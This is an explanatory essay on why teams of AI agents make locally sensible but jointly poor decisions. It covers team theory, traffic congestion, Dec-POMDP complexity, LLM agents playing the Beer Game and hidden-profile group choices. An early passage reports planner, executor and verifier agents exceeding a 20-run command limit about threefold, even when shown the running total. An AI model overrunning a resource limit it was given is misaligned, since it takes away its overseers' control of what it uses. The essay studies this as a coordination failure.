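# Can teams of AI agents avoid the failures of local decision-making?

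## How sensible local decisions produce bad joint results

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers that act in the same environment, each with part of the information and often part of the task. Economists and control engineers have studied such groups since the 1950s, mostly with firms and machines in mind. Developers now build them from language models. One model plans, others search, write code or check results, and they pass messages to each other. Such a team has advantages over a human organization because its members can be copies of one model and can all read the same record. Whether these advantages prevent the mistakes human groups make depends on what causes those mistakes.

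An agent here is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, usually a language model with tools such as a search engine or a command line. Its context is the text available to it when it makes a decision, including instructions, documents, the results of earlier actions and messages from others. Two copies of the same model can have different contexts, and therefore different information to work with.

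A local-perspective failure occurs when agents make decisions that each look right to the agent making them but together produce a bad result. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes a small example from TeamBench, a set of tests for agent teams. A planner wrote the plan, an executor ran commands and a verifier checked the result, with a limit of 20 command runs for the team. Each agent had a good reason for each run, but together they used about three times the limit. Teams exceeded the limit in all five trials. When Heng showed the agents the running total, they still exceeded it in four trials out of five. Five trials is a small sample, but not knowing the total can't be the whole explanation. The teams stayed within the limit only when the software around the agents kept the count and refused the twenty-first run.

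Sensible local decisions can produce bad joint results for at least three reasons. Agents may lack facts that others hold, pursue goals that cover only part of what matters, or not have agreed on a joint plan. Real failures mix these causes, though simple examples can isolate each one, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

### Missing information

Two agents each see a different bit, set to 0 or 1 by a separate fair coin flip. Each must report whether the two bits match. Suppose the first agent sees a 1. The other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so either answer has a one-half chance of being right, however carefully the agent reasons about its own bit. If the team scores only when both agents are right, agreeing to always report "match" raises their chance of scoring from one quarter, with independent guesses, to one half.

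If the first agent sends its bit to the second, the second knows both bits and is always right. The first is still guessing, because only the receiver learns anything from a message. If the second then sends back its own bit or the answer, both agents are right every time, using two messages of one bit each.

Heng gives a general condition for this kind of failure. An agent can guarantee a valid action exactly when some single action is valid in every state of the world that fits what it can see. If there are k such states (two in the bit game) and each needs a different action, the best success rate that any strategy can guarantee is 1/k. This is because the agent behaves the same way in all k states, so its chances of success in them add up to at most one, and the smallest is at most 1/k.

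The condition also applies to groups. Agents that only talk among themselves can't learn anything that their combined observations don't contain. Talking works in the bit game because the combined observations contain the answer. Heng tested the opposite case with 40 tasks in which three teams commit, revert and re-apply changes to one shared setting, and a model must name the setting's current state. The model solved all 40 when it could see the deciding event. When the event was hidden, it solved between 12 and 17, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes made no significant difference. Adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40.

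One remedy is a coordinator, a single agent that receives every agent's information or requests and decides for all of them. It usually works from reports, which leave things out. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) illustrates this with a service center that has room for eleven of its twelve appointments. An outside provider may be able to take one appointment, but the provider's name appears only in that appointment's record, which a specialist agent reads. In a one-bit report, the specialist can tell the coordinator either whether a particular provider is free or whether any provider is free. The two reports are equally short and accurate, but a yes to the first question completes the plan, while a yes to the second only tells the coordinator which record to open to find the provider's name.

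Ao and colleagues split a planner's probability of error into two parts, V + e. V is the lowest error achievable with the information at hand, and e is the extra error from using that information badly. Reasoning again over the same reports can reduce only e, while opening another record can reduce V. So having a reviewer agent reread the same reports helps a lot if the first agent was careless, but not at all if the first agent had already made the best use of them.

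Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, separate a system's coordination (who talks to whom, who decides) from the information available to it and from the individual agents. Drawing on Ao and colleagues, they argue that many published comparisons of agent teams with single agents change coordination and information together. In these comparisons, the team also gets more tool calls or longer transcripts, so its better score may come from the extra information. They tested five team arrangements on 100 prediction-market questions, keeping the model, tools and prompt template the same. No difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

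### Partial goals

Agents can know everything relevant and still do badly together. The standard example is a traffic problem that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a station. The wide road takes one hour regardless of traffic. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, and it is faster whenever anyone takes the wide one. Every driver who wants to arrive early therefore takes the narrow road, x rises to 1, and everyone spends an hour.

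Roughgarden (2020), in *Resource Augmentation*, compares this with the best possible split. If a fraction x takes the narrow road, the average cost is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers then need an hour, as before, and the other half need thirty minutes. The ratio between the selfish result and the best one, here 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3, has the name "price of anarchy".

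The drivers need no further facts, but they ignore the delay they cause others. A driver on the narrow road spends x hours, but the total travel time on that road is x², which grows at the rate 2x, so drivers consider only half of the time they add. The loss can be far larger on other roads. If the narrow road takes x^d hours, with d large, selfish drivers all still use it and spend 1 hour each. For d = 100, sending 5% of them to the wide road would cut the average to about 0.06 hours. Roughgarden shows that the ratio of the selfish average to the lowest possible average has no upper limit as d grows.

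Roughgarden and Éva Tardos also proved that in any such network, selfish traffic spends no more total time travelling than twice as much traffic would under the best possible routing, so spare capacity can sometimes substitute for central control.

The other solution is to change the goal. If every driver cared about the average time, they would not all stay on the narrow road, since a driver who left it when it was full would lose nothing and would spare the others some delay. Drivers would keep moving to the wide road until half had left. They would also need a way to decide which half moves, because identical drivers who reason identically may all move at once. AI agents get partial goals when they work for different owners, or when one owner gives each of them a piece of a job with its own measure of success. Partial goals often come with partial information. In a supply chain, for example,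 each firm sees mainly its neighbor's orders and looks after its own stock, and swings in orders grow as they move up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

### No agreement on a joint plan

Suppose now that two agents share all the facts and have exactly the same goal. They exchange files in an old format, and a better format is available. The team's payoff depends on what both do:

| | Second agent keeps the old format | Second agent switches |
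|---|---|---|
| **First agent keeps the old format** | 4 | 0 |
| **First agent switches** | 0 | 10 |

Both agents can read this table, and both would prefer 10. But if only one agent switches from the old format, the team drops from 4 to 0, so each agent's best reply to the other's current choice is to keep using the old format.

If an agent thinks the other will switch with probability p, switching yields 10p on average and staying yields 4(1 − p), so switching is better when p exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. An agent that predicts from past behavior may not reach even this low threshold, because its partner has used the old format every time so far. A message could help, but unlike the one in the bit game, it would convey an intention, which the receiver would have to believe, rather than a fact about the world.

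The general theory behind this example is the economics of teams. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) treated the team as the simplest form of organization and so the first to study, and he later wrote the standard book on the subject with Roy Radner. Radner (2018), in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a group whose members have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. Team theory falls between the theory of individual choice and game theory. In a team problem, all agents share one payoff but do not share all information. The bit game is a team problem, and the format game is the limiting case in which the agents also share all information. Pigou's drivers are not a team because they do not share a payoff.

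Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, writes the theory down compactly. The world is in some state s with probability p(s). Agent i observes ηᵢ(s), some function of the state, and follows a decision rule δᵢ that assigns a decision to each possible observation. The team wants the rules that maximize its expected payoff:

Σₛ p(s) · u(s, δ₁(η₁(s)), …, δ_N(η_N(s))).

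A set of rules is optimal if no other set gives a higher payoff. It is "person-by-person satisfactory" if no agent can raise the payoff by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. Every optimal set passes this test, but so do some sets that aren't optimal, such as "both keep the old format".

According to Varaiya, the two notions coincide for a finite number of states under suitable convexity and differentiability conditions. For a payoff to be maximized, these conditions amount to a smooth landscape with one hill. Anywhere below the top, at least one agent can move uphill by adjusting its own decision, so improvements by one agent at a time lead to the summit. Smoothness matters because on a sharp ridge every single-agent move can lead down even when a combined move leads up. The traffic problem has this form once all drivers share the goal of a low average time. The format game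 doesn't, because there is nothing halfway between two file formats and the peaks at 4 and 10 have a payoff of 0 between them.

This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that teams should have less trouble adjusting quantities than choosing among incompatible conventions, interfaces or divisions of labor. Finding the best set of rules can be hard even when the team acts only once. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved the general one-shot problem NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in every case, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

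### How hard it is to plan for a team

Most teams act repeatedly, and what they do now changes what they see later. The usual model for this is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, work that dates from 2004, explain it with two robots that want to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own position and can't see the other, and a robot that tries to move sometimes stays where it is. In symbols, a Dec-POMDP for m agents consists of:

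- a finite set S of states, with a starting state (for the robots, their two positions);
- a set Aᵢ of actions for each agent i;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_m), the chance that the joint action moves the world from state s to s′;
- one reward R(s, a₁, …, a_m) for the whole team;
- a set Ωᵢ of observations for each agent, and probabilities O(o₁, …, o_m | a₁, …, a_m, s′) for what the agents see after a move;
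- a horizon T, the number of steps.

Each agent follows a local policy, which assigns an action to every sequence of observations it might have made so far. A joint policy is one local policy for each agent, and the task is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. With one agent, this is an ordinary POMDP, the standard model of a single decision-maker who can't see everything.

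The model applies to language models with little adaptation. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) applies it to a team of planner, writer, reviewer, coder and tester. The agents share the task brief, the approved facts and a log of changes. Each keeps its scratchpad and provisional guesses to itself, since these may be wrong and would clutter the other agents' context.

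In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013; first presented in 2000) studied how hard it is to decide whether some joint policy reaches a given total reward. They proved that when the horizon is shorter than the number of states, the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. With the same limit on the horizon, the problem for one agent was already known to be PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution, which may be exponentially long, in exponential time. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class. In the worst case, the known exact methods for one agent need exponential time, and any exact method for two will most likely need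 doubly exponential time.

A lone agent has as many local policies as a team member, so the number of policies alone doesn't explain this gap. With two possible observations per step and ten steps, either agent can have 2,046 different histories, and with two actions it has 2 to the power of 2,046 local policies. But the lone agent can plan for each history separately, working out how likely each state is given what it has seen and picking the best way to continue. A team member can't do that, because the right action also depends on what its partner will do. That depends on what the partner has seen and on the partner's policy, which the planner still has to choose.

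Bernstein and colleagues' proof uses a puzzle in which a huge square grid must be filled with tiles so that all neighboring tiles fit. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position, and the team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule, for instance by clashing in adjacent positions. An agent that saw both positions would only have to name two tiles that fit, but two agents that see one position each must agree beforehand on a correct tiling of the entire grid to be sure of never losing a point.

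Because P is known to differ from NEXP, no planner for a team of AI agents, however capable, can solve every such problem exactly in polynomial time. A general method for turning team problems into one-agent problems of similar size is also unlikely to exist. But the hardness result covers only the worst case, and only the work of finding the best plan in advance. It doesn't imply that a given task is hard, that a team can't find a decent plan, or that two agents do worse than one.

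Goldman and Zilberstein identify some team problems that are easier to solve than the general case. If each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world and the team's reward is a sum of separate rewards, the problem splits into easy one-agent problems. They also give polynomial-time algorithms for certain teams whose members work independently towards a goal state. But they cite a result that approximating the best plan is as hard as finding it in the worst case, so accepting a nearly optimal plan does not always make the problem easier.

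Practitioners settle for less than a guaranteed best joint plan. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2025) studies problems where chance enters only through the unknown starting state, as when several robots must find their way through a partly unknown forest. Its solver finds the best policy for one agent while holding the others fixed, moves on to the next agent, and stops when no agent can improve alone. It was built for problems with up to millions of states, but it may not find the best joint plan. If two agents started at "both keep the old format", the solver would leave them there. The starting policies therefore matter a good deal, and the method includes a separate step for choosing them.

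### What free communication would change

The problem is hard because the agents have separate views. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011), which dates from 2002, analyzes what happens when every agent sends its complete observation at every step, assuming that sending messages carries no penalty and that they arrive instantly and without error. In the bit game, the agents would share both bits. Such a team can't do worse than one that shares less, because its agents can always ignore the extra information. Once all agents have the same history, choosing their actions is the same problem as choosing one combined action for a single agent that sees every observation. The complexity therefore drops from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the one-agent level. If the combined observations always reveal the true state, the problem can be solved in polynomial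 time.

Pynadath and Tambe add that real settings rarely offer such conditions. Messages take bandwidth and may reveal information to competitors. Goldman and Zilberstein point out that deciding what to send is itself a problem, and they found that allowing messages that carry a cost does not change the worst-case complexity. For language models, Heng lists context windows, bandwidth, privacy and authority as limits on sharing. Finding the smallest set of facts that an agent needs is NP-hard, though in one of Heng's experiments a simple search found a sufficient set at 28% of the cost of sharing every field. Agents also exchange ordinary language, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov note that the meaning of a message can drift from one exchange to the next with no obvious error at any step.

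Varaiya argued in 1972 that computing good rules for a team takes much more effort than computing them for one decision-maker, so a designer would choose a team only where physical or institutional constraints rule out central control. He noted a rival view in the literature, that decentralized decisions save computation, and thought this view required studying how agents exchange messages and revise their decisions as they go.

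Agents can still get bad joint results when they share all their information. The theorem is about teams, so it doesn't apply to Pigou's drivers, who could all broadcast their positions and still crowd onto the narrow road. It also assumes that all agents follow one joint policy. Language models produce their outputs partly at random, so two agents with identical contexts may choose plans that are each good but incompatible. A coordinator that assigns the work avoids this, but then every relevant fact has to pass through the coordinator's context.

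## Agents running a supply chain

Supply chains allow a direct comparison between AI agents and people. Management students have long played a simulation in which four firms pass orders along a chain, and many teams end up with the same costly swings in orders. Language models can now play the simulation under the same rules.

### The Beer Game

In the Beer Game, which dates from the 1960s, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, the retailer orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews it. Every firm goes through the same steps each week:

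1. Beer that its supplier shipped two weeks earlier arrives.
2. An order from its customer arrives.
3. The firm ships what it can. Orders it can't fill become a backlog, which it must fill later.
4. It pays 50 cents for each case in stock and a dollar for each case of backlog.
5. It decides how many cases to order.

An order takes about a week to reach the supplier, and the beer arrives three weeks after a firm orders it, or later if the supplier has run out. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players are not allowed to talk to each other. All four players want the lowest total cost for the chain, which makes the game a team problem.

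Customers usually buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 cases a week from then on. Suppose a retailer wants to keep 12 cases in stock. From week 5, it orders 8 cases each week to replace what it sold, plus enough to bring its stock back to 12. The table compares a retailer that bases the extra order only on its stock with one that also subtracts the extra cases it has already ordered, assuming that the wholesaler always delivers in full.

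| Week | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, looking only at stock | 12 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Order, subtracting extra cases on the way | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

When the retailer looks only at its stock, it orders the same missing cases several times. Its stock climbs to 32 cases, and it orders nothing from week 10 to week 13. The wholesaler sees orders jump to 20 and then stop, although customers changed their habits only once. If the wholesaler also looks only at its stock, the swings grow again.

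John Sterman showed in a 1989 experiment that people make this mistake. His account of how players order comes down to a simple rule:

order = expected demand + α(S′ − stock − β · goods on order).

Here S′ is the level a player aims for, α is the share of the gap that the player closes each week, and β is the share of the goods on order that the player takes into account. A player who counted all the goods on order would have a β of 1. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) reports that Sterman's average player had a β of 0.34. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue later told players the exact odds of every level of demand, and the swings remained.

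### Careful firms amplify orders too

The bullwhip effect has causes besides forgetting goods on order. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) traced it to four other practices that can each make sense for an individual firm: updating its forecasts, ordering in batches, inflating orders when it expects a supplier to ration goods, and stocking up when prices are low.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how much forecasting alone contributes to the bullwhip effect. The same four researchers give the derivation in a book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*. A retailer forecasts weekly demand as the average of the last p weeks. It then orders enough to bring its stock, including everything on order, up to L times that forecast. L is the number of weeks from the end of the order week to the start of the arrival week, plus the week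 the goods must last. This equals the lead time, as Simchi-Levi defines it in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, plus one.

Each order replaces last week's sales and adds any change in the target. When the average moves forward by a week, it gains the latest week and drops the oldest one, so the order is

q_t = D_{t−1} + (L/p)(D_{t−1} − D_{t−p−1}),

where D is customer demand. Take L = 2 and p = 5. If customers buy 5 cases more than usual in one week, the average rises by 1 and the target by 2, so the retailer orders 7 extra cases. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average and the retailer orders 2 fewer. If demand varies independently from week to week, the ratio of the two variances is

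Var(q)/Var(D) = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²,

which here equals 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. Safety stock that depends on the forecast error can only raise this figure, so it is a lower bound. The model also lets firms return excess stock free of charge, which simplifies the mathematics and, in simulations, made little difference.

If every other firm forecasts from the orders it receives, the bounds multiply. If the retailer shares customer demand with everyone, each firm can forecast from the real figures. The formula then has the same form, but L becomes the sum of the lead times from the retailer up to that firm. With L = 2 and p = 5 throughout, order variance relative to customer demand is at least:

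| | Firms see only orders | Firms see customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 4.49 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | 9.53 | 6.28 |
| Factory | 20.20 | 9.32 |

Sharing cuts the factory's figure by more than half but leaves it far above 1. All the firms still react to each new forecast, and the factory's target now covers eight weeks of demand, so the target magnifies every change in the forecast.

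A firm can do better by reacting less to changes in demand. Chen and colleagues point out that a firm with a fixed target passes on exactly what its customer ordered, so the ratio is 1. If firms instead use a 20-week average, the ratio is 1.22 per firm and about 2.2 for four firms that share nothing. Four firms that share customer demand but use five-week averages have a ratio of 9.3. A firm with such a steady rule is slow to notice a lasting change, like the jump from 4 to 8 cases. But when demand is stable, firms can nearly eliminate the bullwhip effect without knowing anything about each other.

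### Language models take over the firms

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave each firm in the Beer Game its own agent. All four agents in a game used the same model. Each saw its own stock, backlog, incoming order and last delivery, along with the costs and delays, then placed an order.

The researchers compared the AI teams with more than 100 Georgia Tech students in twelve teams. They left out one team whose costs were about $209,000. The other eleven averaged $3,207 over 20 weeks. The table shows the AI teams' costs, first without help, then when they also learned the current week's customer demand, and then under a cap on spending.

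| Model | No help | Demand shared | Budget cap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,383 | $4,351 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,765 | $1,608 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,559 | $1,235 | $1,063 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | $678 | $708 | $652 |

The lowest figure, $652, is 80% below the student average. It comes from a small model, which Long and colleagues call Qwen-3 4B in their text and Qwen2.5 3B in their cost table.

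Four teams with costs between about $4,700 and $8,800 raise that average considerably. The median student team paid $1,735, less than GPT-5 mini did without help. The best student team paid $695.50, about as much as the best AI setup. So the best model reliably performs as well as a good human team, and its large lead over the average comes mostly from avoiding the very high costs of the worst teams.

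The choice of model mattered most. Supply chain costs were 70% lower with GPT-5 mini than with GPT-4o mini, and 82% lower with Llama 4 Maverick than with the older Llama 3.3 70B. Rewording the goal helped older models, cutting costs with GPT-4o mini by 44%. Long and colleagues call the effect on newer models negligible, but in their results it raised costs by 22% with GPT-5 mini and 70% with Qwen.

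The budget cap stops an agent that has run out of beer from ordering a huge amount at once. It cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen, which seldom placed such orders. The cap doesn't require an agent to understand the chain, but whoever sets it needs some idea of future demand. In a later test, Long and colleagues limited spending to twice total customer demand, which a real firm wouldn't know in advance.

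Sharing information had less predictable effects. A coordinator that saw the whole chain passed on selected facts but left the ordering to the firms. Sharing current customer demand lowered costs for every model, by 7% to 38%. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the newer models did worse with these additions than with current demand alone. Sharing figures on inventory and goods in transit helped little and often made the swings larger.

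Jiang, Hong and colleagues got a different result for inventory data in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026). They told each agent to minimize its own firm's cost and ran 32 games for each combination of DeepSeek or GPT models. When the agents could see the other firms' stock and backlogs, their orders varied less in every combination. The two experiments differ in models, demand and instructions, so it's hard to say which of these explains the different results. But the results don't support a general rule that sharing more data helps or hurts.

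Jiang and colleagues also gave a single firm a stronger reasoning model while the others kept weaker ones. Without shared information, upgrading the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer lowered that firm's cost but raised the cost of the whole chain. The stronger agent was better at protecting its own stock, which raised its neighbors' costs. With shared information this pattern disappeared, and the chain did best when all four firms had both shared information and the stronger model.

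### The same game with different orders

Average costs hide how much the AI teams varied. Long and colleagues ran 25-week games 30 times with the same model, prompt and customer demand:

| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

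In their text they give the range as 26% to 45%, which leaves out Llama.

They use the term "agent bullwhip" for the way this variation grows. The ordinary bullwhip effect compares orders from different weeks of one game. Agent bullwhip compares orders from the same week of different games. If q_{k,t} is the order that firm k places in week t, and Var_r is the variance across repeated runs of the game, agent bullwhip occurs when

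Ψ_k(t) = Var_r(q_{k,t}) / Var_r(q_{k−1,t}) > 1,

where firm k − 1 is the customer of firm k. The definition also covers variance that grows from week to week at a single firm. Both happened with Qwen. In week 15 the retailer placed almost the same order in every game, while orders from the distributor and the factory varied widely. The spread remained when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand can't explain it.

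A common remedy for erratic model output is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 samples per order, and the games varied about as much as before. If each order were a sound choice plus independent noise, 100 samples should have removed most of the spread. They conclude that the model lacks a stable ordering rule. It overreacts to backlogs and neglects goods already on order, and these errors are correlated across samples, so taking more samples repeats them.

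Repeated mistakes can't be the whole explanation, though, because a model that made exactly the same mistake every time would produce 30 identical games. Some differences must remain after the vote, perhaps because two order sizes are almost equally common among the samples. The supply chain then amplifies these differences. A retailer that orders a few extra cases in week 6 has more stock in week 9 and orders less, and its supplier reacts to both changes.

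Long and colleagues describe this process with a simplified model in which every firm's target contains a random error with variance σ². The variance of firm k's orders across runs is then at least

2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^{k−1}),

where Γ is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly firms react to new orders. For example, if each firm aims for three weeks of expected demand and gives the latest order a weight of 0.2 in its forecast, Γ is 2.6 and the factory's variance is at least 56σ². Even a vote that removed 90% of the error at every firm would leave the factory with more than five times the original σ².

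The same problem makes small experiments hard to interpret. In *MANGO Arena*, a November 2026 study by Sara Amar, three small models each ran a four-firm chain for 12 periods, with and without a fire that stopped the supplier's production for three periods. When Amar repeated games with GPT-6 Luna on identical demand, the variance of the supplier's orders relative to customer demand went from 8 to 134 in one case. The fire appeared to make the factory's swings six times larger in one set of games and to have almost no effect in the other. Amar used three demand patterns per setting, too few to decide between these two results.

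### Training one rule for four firms

Voting didn't change the ordering rule, so Long and colleagues changed it by training Qwen. They had the model play a group of complete games with simulated demand, then compared each order with the orders the same firm placed in the same week of the other games. Training made the orders that led to lower costs more likely and the others less likely. This method, group relative policy optimization, doesn't need a separate model to predict the cost of every situation.

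Long and colleagues tested scoring each order by the total cost of the chain, which the team wants to minimize, and by the individual firm's own cost. In both cases, they counted costs either over the entire game or from that week on. They describe the successful method as training on system-level rewards, but the version that worked best, and whose results they report, scored each order by the firm's own cost from that week on. The firms shared one model during training, which learned from all four positions. After training, each firm used its own copy and saw only local information.

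After training, average cost over 25 weeks fell from $1,585 to $952, and the cost of the most expensive of 30 games fell from $2,847 to $1,353. The standard deviation fell from 26% to 13% of the mean. No firm ordered 100 cases or more in a week, even without a budget cap. A budget cap without training lowered average cost by 22% and reduced the standard deviation to 12% of the mean, so most of the gain in reliability doesn't require training.

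Long and colleagues then trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own cost, and this chain did worse than the untrained one. They take this as evidence that local training can't produce coordination across the chain. But the successful version also used each firm's own cost, so the difference must come from pooling the experience in one model. Pooling could help in at least two ways. The shared model is trained on every position in the game, so it may learn a rule that works well when the neighboring firms follow it too. It also gets four times as many examples, which has little to do with coordination. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

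### Messages between firms

Firms could also coordinate during the game by telling each other what they plan to do. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents send their neighbors an order together with a "sensitivity", a short description of how the order would change under other conditions. A distributor might write that it would order 15 more units if demand rose by 10%, and 5 fewer if its supplier could deliver faster. The protocol combines the neighbors' sensitivities into a few shared variables, such as a target inventory, which each agent uses for its next order.

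As in other team problems, each agent's best action depends on its partner's policy, and an agent can learn little about that policy from a single order. A wholesaler that sees a large order can't tell from it whether the retailer expects higher sales to last, but it can partly infer this from a sensitivity.

Chopra and colleagues tested the protocol over 20 rounds of the Beer Game in which demand doubled in round 4. In the comparison games, agents sent their orders and explained them in free-form text. The protocol lowered total cost by 41.8%, from $7,300 to $4,251, and orders settled within three or four rounds instead of ten or more. All the agents used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024, and each setting had only three to five trials. If costs varied as much as they did for GPT-5 mini in Long and colleagues' games, the standard error of each average would be at least 20%. The protocol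 also gave agents an explicit target inventory. Testing agents that had such a target but sent no sensitivities would show how much the messages contributed.

Open conversation didn't keep orders steady in MANGO Arena. Amar gave the four firms a public message board, and well over half of the messages shared orders, stock or forecasts, but the retailers' orders still varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand. The agents often ordered nothing for a few periods and then placed several large orders, although ordering in batches saved them no money. GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing in more than half of its decisions. Some missing orders came from failed calls to the models, which the software at first recorded as orders of zero, but the batching remained after Amar fixed most of these failures.

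### Whole-chain reasoning or a better ordering rule

An AI team could reach a low cost because each agent considers how its orders affect the other firms, or because each agent follows a sensible rule for its own stock. The average cost of a normal game doesn't show which, since a good local rule alone gets close to the lowest cost. Joo and colleagues compared four recent models with a rule that gives each firm a fixed target and ignores the other firms. In normal conditions, every AI team had higher costs than the rule: 4% higher with GPT-6.1 Terra, 16% with GPT-6.2 Sol, 44% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 77% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

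None of these teams showed a bullwhip effect in normal conditions, since orders at every firm varied less than customer demand. But the Opus and Sonnet teams lost money, mainly by holding too much stock, so a chain with steady orders isn't necessarily well run. *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs* (Chen and Samroengraja, 2004) had already questioned whether reducing the bullwhip effect always benefits a chain.

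Most of Long and colleagues' results also fit the local explanation. A spending cap at each firm helped a lot, while data on the other firms' stock often made things worse. The training score that worked best ignored the costs that an order caused elsewhere. The agents may still have thought about the whole chain, but they could have kept costs low without doing so.

A better test makes the right order depend on a firm's place in the chain. Joo and colleagues built one by putting a port between an overseas factory and an importer, which supplies a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11, all four firms learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port for three days from day 17. An update on day 15 raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. All the agents know where the port is, and their goal is to minimize the chain's total cost.

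The best response tested is for the importer alone to build extra stock equal to half the expected shortage. This saves about 6 cost units out of roughly 600 to 700. If all four firms raise their targets by the full expected shortage, the chain's total cost rises by 63 units on average. It rises even when the typhoon does close the port, because the retailer and the wholesaler empty the importer's warehouse just before its supply stops. In one such case, the retailer's backlog fell from 66 to 38 unit-days while the importer's rose from 108 to 147. This is a clear local-perspective failure, because stocking up before a storm looks prudent from every firm's position, and it occurs even though the firms share a warning and a goal.

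Three of the four models, Sol, Opus and Sonnet, overreacted to the warning of a shortage. Even their retailers and wholesalers stocked up, and their chains as a whole ordered about two to four times as much extra stock as a chain that prepared for exactly the expected shortage. The warning raised average costs by 26 units for Sol, 62 for Opus and 169 for Sonnet, though the increase for Sol could be due to chance. When placing orders, Sonnet also took into account at most 27% of the goods it already had on order, less than Sterman's players did, while the other three models took into account between 47% and 90%. Sonnet's importer even ordered more while the port was closed. All four models ran with low reasoning effort and a single prompt on ten demand patterns, so more reasoning or a different prompt might change the result.

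GPT-6.1 Terra came closest to adjusting its orders to each firm's place in the chain. When the update pointed towards a closure, its importer had ordered 4 extra units by day 15, its wholesaler about 1 and its retailer fewer than 1. The importer mentioned the typhoon or the port in 97% of the reasons it gave for its orders in that period, compared with about half at the other firms. Costs for Terra's chain were 17 units higher on average with the warning than without it, but the chain did better with the warning on five of the ten demand patterns. The data therefore don't show whether the warning helped or hurt.

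## Groups whose members each hold part of the facts

A group that must choose one option has an easier task than the members of a supply chain, because its members want the same result, can talk before they decide, and together know enough to find the right answer. Groups of people still often choose the wrong option, and so do most groups of language models.

### A hiring decision that discussion should fix

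Four agents choose between two applicants, Ana and Ben, for a job as warehouse manager. All four have read both application letters, and each has also read one document that the others haven't seen. Suppose that only the eight facts below matter and that they count equally.

| Who knows it | For Ana | For Ben |
|---|---|---|
| All four agents | speaks the staff's two languages | has a degree in logistics; knows the software; lives nearby |
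| Only agent 1 | has excellent references | – |
| Only agent 2 | had the best result in the work test | – |
| Only agent 3 | has run a larger warehouse | – |
| Only agent 4 | can start at once | – |

Suppose four agents must choose between Ana and Ben. Five facts favor Ana and three favor Ben, but each agent sees only two of Ana's facts and all three of Ben's, so all four prefer Ben. This is a hidden profile, a group decision in which the shared facts favor the wrong option and the privately held facts reveal the right one. Voting doesn't help, because all four agents make the same mistake based on the same three facts.

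One message isn't enough either. If agent 1 mentions the references, the other three agents have three facts for each candidate, and agent 1 still prefers Ben. If agent 2 then mentions the work test, agents 3 and 4 prefer Ana, while agents 1 and 2 are undecided. Ana has a majority only after a third agent speaks.

Private facts are also less likely than shared ones to come up by chance. Suppose each agent mentions each fact it knows with probability 1/2. A fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%, and a private fact with probability 50%. The probability that at least three of the four private facts come up is 5/16, or about 31%. Shared facts come up more often because four agents can mention them instead of one, even though no agent favours them.

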